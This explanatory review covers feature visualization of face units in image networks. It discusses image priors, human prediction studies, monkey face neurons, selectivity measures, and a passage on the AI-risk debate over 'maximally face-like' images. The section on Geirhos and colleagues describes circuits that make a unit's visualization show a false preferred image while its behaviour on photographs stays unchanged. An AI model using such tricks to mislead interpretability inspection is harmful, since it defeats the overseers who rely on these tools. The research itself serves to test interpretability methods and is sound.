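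Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks would recognize 500 class pictures made from ResNetV2, a CNN. VGG16 gave the intended label to 90% of the MACO pictures and 20% of those made with the older wave method. The MACO pictures evidently contain more of what different networks use to recognize each class. The test didn't cover hidden units, so it can't show whether MACO pictures what face units respond to more accurately.

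When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, the noise and the mask that hides unimportant regions, the average class score in a transformer rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs of the class. They caution that realistic pictures do not necessarily explain a network well, and that an informative picture may have to depart from the mix of spatial frequencies found in natural images.

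Another option is to change the network instead of the search. Adversarial training teaches a network to label images correctly despite small alterations designed to mislead it. Fel and colleagues note that networks that are robust in this way produce high-frequency patterns less often. If a picture from such a network showed a detailed face without an image prior, the detail would have to come from the network.

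A robustly trained network is a different network from the one that produced the blob, and its training might lead it to rely on features that ordinary training leaves weak. If visualizing it produced a detailed face, that would show that the architecture can hold such detail while learning the same labels, which would be evidence against limited capacity as the explanation for the blob. It would not show that the ordinary network represents the same detail.

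### Generators that supply the face

The strongest priors come from a second network that has learned what images look like. A generator turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. The 2016 deep generator networks method works this way. Plug and play generative networks (PPGN), a method from later that year, learned its prior with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to clean up noisy inputs. *Feature Visualization* says such learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but warns that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

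The formula that Zhou and colleagues recommend for visualizing a unit shows how a prior can add a whole face. They draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βa(x))

where p is the probability of an image among natural ones and β sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. Suppose that a unit detects only a skin-coloured oval, so it responds equally to a head with eyes and to the same head without them. The two activations are equal and cancel when one compares the probabilities:

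q(eyes) / q(no eyes) = p(eyes) / p(no eyes)

If 999 out of 1,000 such heads in natural images have eyes, 999 out of 1,000 samples will have eyes. The formula is working as intended, because it changes the distribution of natural images only as much as the unit requires. But a viewer could easily conclude from the samples that the unit detects eyes.

Zhou and colleagues guided the search with one feature of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and with a score for how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Across four images, the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The experiment covers one feature and one prompt, but it shows that a high activation does not guarantee that everything in the picture contributes to it.

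A public gallery shows a similar comparison for channels of an extended InceptionV1 trained to classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Both images in each pair maximize the average activation of the same late-layer channel. The left image comes from a search over pixels, and the right one from a search over the outputs of StyleGAN2, a generator known for realistic portraits.

A StyleGAN2 trained on portraits draws a complete face for almost any list of numbers, so the right-hand pictures can show which kinds of face a channel responds to most, but not whether it needs a complete face. If the search repeatedly ended with glasses or a beard, for example, that would be evidence that the channel responds more to faces with those features, because the generator can also draw faces without them. The pixel search can leave out the nose or scatter eyes over the canvas, but it can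 also produce noise.

One could compare how strongly the two images in such a pair excite the channel. If an incomplete face in the pixel image excited it as much as the portrait did, the channel could respond strongly without the missing parts. If the portrait excited it much more, the pixel search must have missed something that excites the channel, though that could be skin colour rather than the shape of the nose.

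A generator adds details that were common in its training images, but it can also lose details it never learned to produce. For example, the deep generator network draws faces badly, which could make a face unit seem cruder than it is.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods still use hand-written rules. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on large pixel values with total variation and random transformations, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make one picture for a group of neurons. Other recent methods take more of the picture from real photographs or image generators.

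To visualize a hidden unit, *VITAL* collects the patches of training photographs that activate the unit most, which for a face unit would mostly be faces. It then adjusts an image until the activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for those patches. To compare distributions, it sorts each channel's values and matches the sorted lists.

Sorting discards position, so in a layer whose units each cover only one eye, two misplaced eyes give roughly the same sorted list as two correctly placed ones. Information about layout has to come from layers with larger receptive fields. This may be one reason the method has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, a limitation that *VITAL* reports and that the older methods share. A picture of a face unit made this way could have convincing parts without being good evidence of configuration.

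*VITAL* multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, to keep the reference photographs from adding features that the unit ignores. The paper gives the example of grass, which might appear in many photographs of birds and activate many channels, but should not appear in a visualization of a beak detector. If the relevance estimates are accurate, the same correction should remove the eyes from a visualization of a unit that detects only skin.

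*DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that activate chosen neurons in a classifier. If the best prompt amounts to "a person wearing a collar", Stable Diffusion will usually add a face. Zhou and colleagues object that many hidden features are hard to put into words, so a prompt may not describe them well.

Their alternative, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. After each step, EnergyDPS slightly adjusts the image, without a prompt, to raise the feature's activation. On 100 randomly chosen DINOv3 features, it reached about the same average activation as MACO (16.2 against 16.5), and human raters found its pictures clearer. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may still favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the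 model uses. A face unit that responds to three dark dots might be one such case.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to diffusion models, which generate images, and starts its search from an image already steered towards the chosen feature. This should make the result more realistic, but if the starting image contains a face, some of the face in the result may be left over from it.

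### The jaguar's spots and legs

Yosinski and colleagues used their pictures to challenge the common view that a classifier, which only has to choose between labels, learns whatever separates them and ignores the rest. On this view, a network can recognize a jaguar by the spots on its fur, so it need not represent that a jaguar has four legs. Earlier searches seemed to confirm this because they had produced unrecognizable images.

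They suggested that the priors in those searches might simply have been too weak. In terms of probability, a classifier provides p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. To produce a typical image for that label, one also needs p(x), the probability of the image itself:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

A poor model of p(x), the distribution of natural images, can spoil a visualization even if the classifier has learned a lot about jaguars. Yosinski and colleagues used simple priors, but some of their pictures of beetles had structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They concluded that the network's weights encode a jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs.

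This is persuasive because the priors are so simple. Decay treats each pixel separately, and a narrow blur only mixes nearby pixels. Neither contains information about how parts of a beetle 100 pixels apart should fit together, so that information must have come from the classifier. Yosinski and colleagues expected that better, learned priors would reveal much more structure. But a learned prior can contain its own information about legs, so an image of a jaguar with four legs would be weaker evidence about the classifier, even if it looked much better.

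The same reasoning applies to faces. If a search with only decay and a narrow blur produces two eyes above a mouth, the arrangement probably comes from the network. A perfect portrait from StyleGAN2 could be much weaker evidence that the network learned that arrangement. The jaguar argument, however, concerns a class that the network has to name, and faces are not one of its classes. Legs may help the network identify a jaguar in a photograph where the spots are hard to see.

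Missing features are harder to interpret. When Nguyen and colleagues started a search for the bell pepper class from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole pepper without the stuffing. They suggest that the network might never have associated stuffing with peppers, that the starting image might have had too little influence, or that whole peppers might be so common that the search tends towards them. A blob in place of a face could have similar explanations, even when the rest of the picture is sharp.

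### The dispute over a maximally face-like image

The difference between recognizing a face and drawing the most face-like image possible also came up in the debate about the risks of advanced AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) responds to the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence partly because human values are fragile, so an AI that learned them almost correctly could still leave out something essential. Grace replies that human faces could be called fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet systems that learn to produce faces don't usually make that kind of mistake.

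Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was not persuaded, and wanted to see a "maximally-facelike image" that looked human. He argued that an AI may be able to tell what a face is, but when asked for the most face-like thing possible, it produces something that doesn't look much like a human face.

Some commenters replied that he was confusing sampling from a face generator, which produces images that resemble its training images, with searching for the image with the highest "faceness". One commenter set all of StyleGAN2-ADA's input numbers to zero, their most probable value, and reported that the output was a normal human face. However, the most probable input need not give the most probable image, because the generator can stretch some regions of its input space and compress others. The commenters agreed that maximizing a classifier's face score would probably give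 something strange, but said that people who want pictures of faces don't do that.

Defenders of Soares answered that maximization is the relevant case. Someone who wants a really good essay, not just a typical one, needs a reliable way to judge quality. If an AI searches for plans that score highly on a learned measure of human values, that measure has to remain accurate for plans unlike any in its training data. Critics responded that future systems might combine a score with a model of what is typical, as guided diffusion models do. The defenders thought this would trade quality for typicality and could rule out good but unusual plans.

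The evidence on priors partly supports both sides. Maximizing an ordinary image classifier's score without restrictions produces noise, as Soares would expect. Generators and diffusion models can produce normal faces, as his critics said, and can raise a classifier's score at the same time. These findings are compatible because they come from different procedures.

However, a strange-looking maximizing image does not show that a network has learned little about faces. A unit could rank every real photograph correctly and still respond more strongly to an image unlike any in the training data. Zhou and colleagues add that in high dimensions, the highest-scoring image can be very different from typical ones. Human vision may have the same property. One participant in the debate guessed that an image optimized for a person's face-detecting circuits would look bizarre too, and another suggested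 that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, might be a mild example.

A human-looking result would not necessarily answer Soares either, since the prior might have supplied the face. The CelebA gallery comes close to the comparison the two sides described, because it shows the same channels maximized with and without a generator. But these are hidden channels, and the gallery has no score for "face". The network was also trained only on portraits, so it never had to distinguish faces from anything else, and nothing in its training required it to learn what makes an image a face.

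One of Soares's defenders proposed a more revealing case, in which a classifier guides a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those containing faces. The defender predicted that getting good faces out of this setup would be very hard or impossible. If good faces did appear, much of their detail would have to come from the classifier, since the diffusion model's training images contained no faces. Bad faces would be harder to interpret, because the diffusion model might push the image away from faces however much the classifier had learned about them.

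Even a clear result about how much classifiers learn about faces would not settle the argument about AI risk. That argument also depends on whether future AI systems will search for extreme values of a learned score, and on whether a learned measure of human values would fail in the same way as a face detector.

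## How well a preferred image predicts what a unit does

Someone who has seen a unit's preferred image should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. If they can't, it matters little how much the preferred image looks like a face. Several groups have tested whether people can make these predictions, and one has studied mathematically when such predictions are possible.

### An eye or a whole face

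If a unit's preferred image shows a dog's face, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to an eye. Photographs rarely show which, because dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces. Supporters of feature visualization expected synthesized images to be more informative, because the search that produces them adds only what raises the unit's activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that people who know what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the unit's response. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square of each with a uniform colour. They kept two versions of each photograph, with the square placed where it left the activation lowest in one and highest in the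 other. Participants had to pick the version that activated the channel more.

Four groups of 50 crowd workers also saw nine reference images for the channel. One group saw synthesized images, another saw the photographs that activated the channel most, and a third saw a mixture of the two. The fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A fifth group saw no reference images.

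Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. People without reference images scored 60%, and people with synthesized images scored 68%. The other three groups scored 66% to 67%, not significantly different from the synthesized-image group. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

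People can beat chance without references because some regions of a photograph are obviously more important than others. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object is correct 63% of the time. People were wrong 40% of the time without references and 32% of the time with synthesized images, so the images prevented about one error in five.

This task is easier than deciding whether a unit detects an eye or a whole face. If one square covers a dog's head and the other covers grass, a participant can answer correctly without knowing which part of the head matters. In a face 100 pixels wide, a 90-pixel square can hide both eyes and the nose. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size limits the precision of the test. But if people often cannot tell from a preferred image which of two large regions matters, it is risky to conclude from the image alone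 that a unit detects a whole face.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. People did well on a few channels, including one that apparently responds to yellow and black, but were close to chance on most. The study has no separate score for face units, which could be among the easier ones.

### Larger networks and harder photographs

A larger network has more units, so it might give each feature its own unit instead of mixing several in one. If so, its face units should be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether units in larger networks are easier to understand, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of them had trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's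 one million or so.

Participants saw two photographs, one from the top of a unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and guessed which activated the unit more. They had nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly as references. With photographs as references, people answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved the score. Synthesized references were less helpful in every network. They worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training than for an ordinary one, but photographs were more helpful even for the adversarially trained network.

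These scores depended on using extreme photographs. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy with synthesized references dropped almost to chance, even though a photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. A person who correctly sees a face in a preferred image may therefore have little idea how the unit responds to a less than ideal face.

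Even the 80% is partly an artefact of the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, ViT-B/32, presumably because they could rule out one of the two photographs by its resemblance to the weakly activating references. The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 above the transformer, 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when each score is compared with its new baseline.

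Other work suggests that network size may matter. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability varies strongly between networks and that smaller, less accurate CNNs often score lower, but it computes its scores from each unit's example images, not from people's predictions. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) also introduces an automatic score, which correlates well with human results. According to Colin and colleagues, the differences in this score between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

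None of these scores measures how much facial detail a unit detects. A unit that responds to any three dark patches in a triangle could be much easier to predict than one that responds to a particular shape of nose. So the fact that larger networks don't score higher is not evidence against the capacity explanation.

### Preferred images alongside photographs

In the occlusion experiment, the mixed group saw five photographs and four synthesized images per channel, and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. The experiment therefore did not support a common defence of feature visualization, that people should use it together with photographs.

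Colin and colleagues obtained better results with a different task. They showed people a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps marking where a feature was active in each photograph. Participants then clicked where in a new photograph they expected the feature to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score ranged from 71 to 86 across six transformers. People can evidently learn something from this combination, but every group saw the MACO picture, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. The features were also combinations of units, each chosen to respond to one thing, and none came from a CNN.

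People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. When they described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the transformer with the lowest score on the clicking task.

In a study reported in *VITAL*, 58 participants rated how well pictures of hidden units matched the photographs that activate those units. *VITAL*'s pictures received far more high ratings than MACO's and also did best in a separate multiple-choice test. However, *VITAL* imitates the statistics of such photographs, so the method itself partly accounts for the good match. Participants also did not have to predict how a unit's response would change if an eye were covered.

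Photographs can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues point out that if researchers collect every image that activates a unit above some threshold, many of the images will be only just above it. A slightly different threshold can therefore change much of the collection, and with it what the unit seems to detect.

### Making a unit show a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could change a unit's preferred image without changing how the unit responds to photographs. They built an example from a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. These three feed into two further units, B and C, and then a final unit A. One way to write the circuit is:

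B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. The unit therefore responds to feathers. During a visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The search then follows the gradient of the doughnut unit and draws a doughnut. This works from the first step because the search starts from noise, which looks nothing like a photograph.

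Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, so that each class's preferred image was that of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the Mona Lisa appear as the preferred image of units.

Their other method needs no detector. Synthesized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added extra units that stay at zero for photographs. These units become active only above the range of activation that photographs produce, and there they control the search for the preferred image. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had almost the same preferred image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

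Nobody has any reason to suspect such a circuit in the networks whose face units look like blobs. The experiment shows that a unit's preferred image can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs, but not how closely the two are related in an ordinary network.

### How an ordinary network processes synthesized images

If a synthesized picture of a cat shows what a network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an unmodified InceptionV1, using pictures of its classes made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they calculated how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthesized picture of its class. They then rescaled the result:

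score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

A score of 1 means the picture is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That may be too strong, because photographs of different classes share general statistics, such as the balance of coarse and fine contrast, that synthesized images lack. A picture could contain real features of cats and still score close to 0 because its other properties are so unnatural. The test also covers only class pictures, from one method and one network, so it provides no direct evidence about the hidden units that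 respond to faces.

The low scores are a problem for anyone who uses a preferred image to judge which facial details a network has learned, because the low-scoring layers include some that detect parts of objects. If a synthesized face activates these layers in an unusual way, a nose missing from that image may reveal little about how the network processes the nose in a photograph.

### What a maximum can guarantee

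A better search would not remove the whole difficulty. Take two imaginary units whose activations depend on how clearly an image shows eyes, p, and a mouth, q, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

a₁ = 0.9p + 0.1q

a₂ = 0.1p + 0.9q

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the eyes and mouth are fully visible and their minimum of 0 when neither is, so they have the same preferred image, a face with eyes and a mouth. Covering the mouth lowers the first unit's activation to 0.9 and the second's to 0.1, a difference the preferred image doesn't show.

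Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x, a list of values between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. They assume visualization works perfectly, so the user knows which image gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and both activation values. The user may then apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new image.

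A user who ignores the pictures can always guess the midpoint between the two activations. That guess is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

By the first theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every unit f and every rule, there is another function of the same type that has the same two extreme images and activations, and on which the rule's largest error is at least this big. The result holds for functions in general, neural networks, neural networks trained in the standard way to minimize their error on data, functions made of flat pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall as an input increases.

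A second theorem covers an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The preferred images can't guarantee a correct answer to that either, even if the user knows that the function is convex (bowl-shaped). Guarantees are possible for a function that is constant or depends linearly on a single input. The user can also answer the easier question if they know a low enough limit on how fast the activation can change between similar images.

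These theorems describe the worst case. They count errors on every possible image, including random noise, and cover every function of the given type, however unlikely training is to produce it. They also assume the user sees only one image for each extreme. Real units might behave much more predictably on photographs, and a varied set of images would contain more information than a single maximum. So the theorems rule out a guarantee that preferred images predict a unit's behavior, but the images may still help somewhat, as they did in the occlusion experiment. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

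### Images evolved for monkey face neurons

Macaque monkeys are a useful comparison because they see faces in enough detail to tell individuals apart. Their inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, has patches of face-selective neurons, which respond more to faces than to other things.

Researchers can't calculate the gradient of a living neuron, so they have to search for its preferred image without one. *XDream* (2020) describes a method that combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. A monkey looks at generated images while an electrode records the neuron. The algorithm keeps the images that caused the most firing, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats the process.

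Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used this method and asked people what the resulting images looked like. They measured each neuron's preference with an index:

FSI = (r_f − r_nf) / (r_f + r_nf)

Here r_f is the neuron's average response to faces and r_nf its average response to other objects, both after subtracting its background firing. A neuron counted as a face neuron if the index was above 0.5, which normally means that it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects. The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 for neurons that did not prefer faces.

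The evolved images excited the face neurons about as much as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved images. Yet people seldom thought the evolved images looked like faces. When asked to describe them in one word, people answered "monkey" 14% of the time, "dog" 5% and "face" 4%.

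In another task, people chose which of two photographs was more similar to an evolved image. For face-neuron images, they chose a face 68% of the time when one was available, but they chose dogs slightly more often (70%). The remaining four tasks included a control for the generator's limits, in which the generator redrew photographs of faces as closely as it could.

| Task | Face photographs | Faces redrawn by the generator | Evolved for face neurons | Evolved for other neurons |
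|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "face" when it was among five labels | 97% | Almost always | 44% | 27% |
| Spread of clicks when asked to click on the mouth (0 = all in one place) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Said that the image contained a face | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% |
| Average rating for "faceness", from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The clicking task comes closest to testing configuration. If the images had a clear facial layout, people should have agreed on where the mouth was, but they agreed only slightly more than they did for images evolved for other neurons.

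Face neurons tended to fire more for natural images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44, which on its own might suggest that the neurons detect faces as such. But the evolved images caused strong firing despite their low ratings. One participant in the debate about maximally face-like images had guessed something close to this, though the experiment tested single neurons and not an animal's whole face-recognition system.

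Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, not to the concept of a face. Monkeys can still tell individuals apart, so a visual system can represent faces in detail even when the preferred images of its face neurons hardly look like faces. The same could be true of a CNN, so the flesh-coloured blob in auduno's picture is not enough to show that VGG-S lacked facial detail. But the comparison with monkeys is no evidence that VGG-S had such detail, because monkeys have reasons to recognize individuals, while ImageNet classification doesn't require it.

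People recognized most of the redrawn faces as faces, so the generator's limits are probably not the main reason the evolved images look strange. However, Bardon and colleagues made the redrawn faces by using gradients to match a photograph, while the evolved images came from a genetic search guided by a neuron's firing. That search may have been more likely to find other images that excited the neuron as much as a face would. This would explain why the evolved images look odd even though the neurons responded strongly to them.

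Monkeys might also see the images as more face-like than the human judges did, or less. Another limitation is that each image was evolved for a single neuron or a small cluster. Bardon and colleagues accept that a population of neurons could represent the category of faces even if each neuron responds only to features found in faces. An image that excited a whole population in the pattern typical of faces might look much more like one. The same may be true of combinations of units in a CNN.

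Later work on monkeys supports the idea that individual face neurons respond to fairly general features. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) found that these neurons preferred objects in which people see faces mainly because of local features, such as dark holes in a leather belt or the roundness of an egg yolk. The preference did not require a face-like arrangement. A model built on an ImageNet-trained CNN could account for it, even though the researchers fitted the model to the neurons' responses using only images without real or illusory faces. Features learned for recognizing objects are apparently enough to explain part of what face neurons do.

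Detecting a face may also differ from analysing it. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) describes a theory in which the brain first detects whether an image is a face and only then processes its features in detail. A search that rewards a neuron's total firing could find images that pass the first stage but have no detailed features to process in the second.

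## How face units respond to photographs and altered faces

Researchers can also use photographs, rather than synthesized images, to study what a face unit responds to. They can turn the faces upside down or move their parts, for example, to find out which level of face structure the response depends on.

### What a selectivity score measures

Researchers usually score a network unit with the face-selectivity index (FSI) that Bardon and colleagues used for monkey neurons. The index is the unit's average response to faces minus its average response to other images, divided by the sum of the two averages. If activations are never negative, the index runs from −1, for a unit that responds only to other images, to 1, for a unit that responds only to faces.

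A very crude detector can score close to 1. Suppose that a unit compares the brightness of a patch with the average brightness of two spots above it, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

a = max(0, patch − average of the two spots)

In a photograph of a face, the eye regions might have a brightness of 0.3 and the skin below them 0.8, which gives an activation of 0.5. Suppose that every face gives this value and that the comparison set contains 20 photographs of objects. One shows a white electrical socket with two dark holes, for which the activation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other 19 give 0, so the average for objects is 0.04 and

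FSI = (0.5 − 0.04) / (0.5 + 0.04) ≈ 0.85

This index is far above the 0.5 that Bardon and colleagues required of a face neuron, yet the unit responds most strongly to the socket. Covering a person's mouth would not change the unit's activation, and replacing the eyes with black buttons would increase it. If all 20 objects were sockets, the unit's index would be −0.23.

The score therefore depends heavily on the comparison images. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, reduced this problem by using several image sets. They studied eight ResNet-50 networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They first picked units that responded more to faces than to objects and scenes, then retested them on two other sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the final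 layer, 3.6% of the units counted as face-selective, and as a group they still responded more to faces in the new sets, while candidates from earlier layers and from an untrained network did not. This procedure excludes units that respond to an incidental feature of one image set, but the two-spot unit could still pass if none of the sets contained many objects like sockets.

### Measures that disagree

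*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet. One is precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating photographs that belong to a single class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Another measure uses the FSI formula with one ImageNet class in place of faces.

Unit 1199 in the sixth layer looks like a monarch butterfly detector by both measures. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most show monarchs, and it scores 0.92 on the FSI-like measure. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the test images, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

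A lower threshold catches more butterflies but lets in other things. The study looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, defined as

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other photographs below it. The unit's best value was 0.82, but about 99% of the photographs above the corresponding threshold were not monarchs. The study concludes that the networks it tested have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

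That last percentage is largely due to how rare monarchs are. Among roughly 720,000 photographs, if a unit fired for 90% of monarchs and 10% of everything else, about 98% of the photographs it fired for would not show a monarch. Faces appear in about 17% of ImageNet photographs, so for a face unit with the same two rates, only about 35% of the photographs it fired for would not show a face. The study measured selectivity only for labelled classes, so it has no figures for faces.

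Another of its examples raises a bigger problem for identifying face units by their preferred images. People described the synthesized images for unit 183 in the fifth layer as dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". A unit could likewise look like a face unit in its preferred image and top photographs, yet respond more strongly on average to another class.

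### Face filters in object-trained networks

Malakhova (2018), in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, looked for face-selective filters in a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. She collected 300 images in four categories: human faces, dogs, cars and "i-see-face" pictures, in which people see a face in an object or a cloud. For each filter and image, she took the highest activation at any position and rescaled it so that the filter's values ran from 0 to 1. A filter's selectivity for a category was then

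selectivity = (sum over the category's images) / (sum over all images)

A filter that responded only to faces would score 1.

Most of the face-related units were in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The last four of the 13 convolutional layers had substantial shares of category-specific filters. Dog filters outnumbered face filters, as Malakhova expected from ImageNet's many dog labels. Filters for cars and illusory faces were common in lower layers, perhaps because those pictures have distinctive simple statistics.

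The illusory faces make this a better test than a comparison with ordinary objects. The two-spot unit would respond to both illusory and real faces, so its total would be split between two categories and its score for real faces would be low. A filter with a high score must respond to something in human faces that dogs and face-like objects lack, which could be the shape of the features or could be skin. However, it is unclear how high the scores were. The paper gives a threshold of 0.01 without explaining it, and with four categories of equal size, even a filter with no preference would score about 0.25.

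Malakhova also used PPGN, which relies on a learned image prior, to generate pictures for the selective filters. The pictures shared some properties with their categories, though she warns that they may look corrupted because hidden filters need not have clear preferences. Because the prior is so strong, the pictures are poor evidence for or against the filters having learned facial detail.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, counted face units in five CNNs (VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet101 and DenseNet169). They kept the weights from ImageNet training and retrained only the last layer to separate faces from objects. All five networks were more than 97% accurate. The researchers then looked for units whose activation correlated with correct answers. Of the units that feed the last layer, 10% to 20% were face units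 by this criterion, 20% to 30% were object units and fewer than 10% were both.

Zhao and colleagues retrained only the layer that receives input from the units they recorded, so the retraining cannot have changed how those units respond. The units already responded to faces this way beforehand, although Zhao and colleagues write that the networks developed these units during the retraining.

The counts also include weakly correlated units. With 300 photographs, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass the significance test, and a unit with that correlation accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the answers. About one in 20 unrelated units would pass by chance. The percentages show that many units carry a little information about whether a face is present, but not that those units detect faces.

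### Illusory faces as a test of arrangement

An electrical socket that looks like a face has no skin, hair or eyelids. If a network treats it as a face, one likely reason is the coarse arrangement of its parts, because two dark patches above a third may be all it shares with a portrait.

The networks in the study by Zhao and colleagues were only slightly susceptible to illusory faces, classifying them as faces 13% to 20% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary objects. In four of the five networks, the average activation pattern for real faces was closer to the pattern for ordinary objects than to the pattern for illusory faces. Coarse arrangement evidently led the networks to classify some pictures as faces, but they mostly used other information to distinguish faces from objects.

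The standard weights for these older architectures probably come from training on ImageNet's original, unblurred photographs. The researchers describe the networks as never having been exposed to human faces because ImageNet's organizers blurred them, but that blurring was done in 2021. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers trained the same architectures on Caltech-256, another set of object photographs, after removing the pictures of people and, in one version, animals as well. The networks trained without people or animals still classified illusory faces as faces 2 to 11 percentage points more often than they did ordinary objects, but the difference was not significant in VGG11 or VGG16.

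### Five training tasks, one architecture

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, asked which kind of training makes a network treat illusory faces as people do. They trained five copies of VGG16. A dual-task network learned to recognize 1,714 people and 423 object categories. A second network learned only the object categories, and a third learned only the people. The fourth learned the object categories plus a single label for all faces, and the fifth learned the people plus a single label for all objects.

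The test set had 96 images: 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 ordinary objects of the same kinds as the illusory faces, such as bell peppers and coffee cups. Other researchers had shown these images to 22 people while recording their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head.

Network activations and magnetic fields are not directly comparable, so Gupta and Dobs compared patterns of similarity. For every pair of images they calculated

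dissimilarity = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between a network's activations for the two images. The 96 images make 4,560 pairs. The MEG data provide a matching list for every 5 milliseconds, and the correlation between the two lists shows how far the network and the brain group the images in the same way.

In the brain data, illusory faces most resembled real faces 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared. By 255 milliseconds, their resemblance to objects had peaked and was stronger than their resemblance to faces. The three networks that had learned object categories matched the brain data best, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the two that had not. Learning to recognize people as well did not improve the match further. These correlations are small and cover all 96 images, not just the illusory faces.

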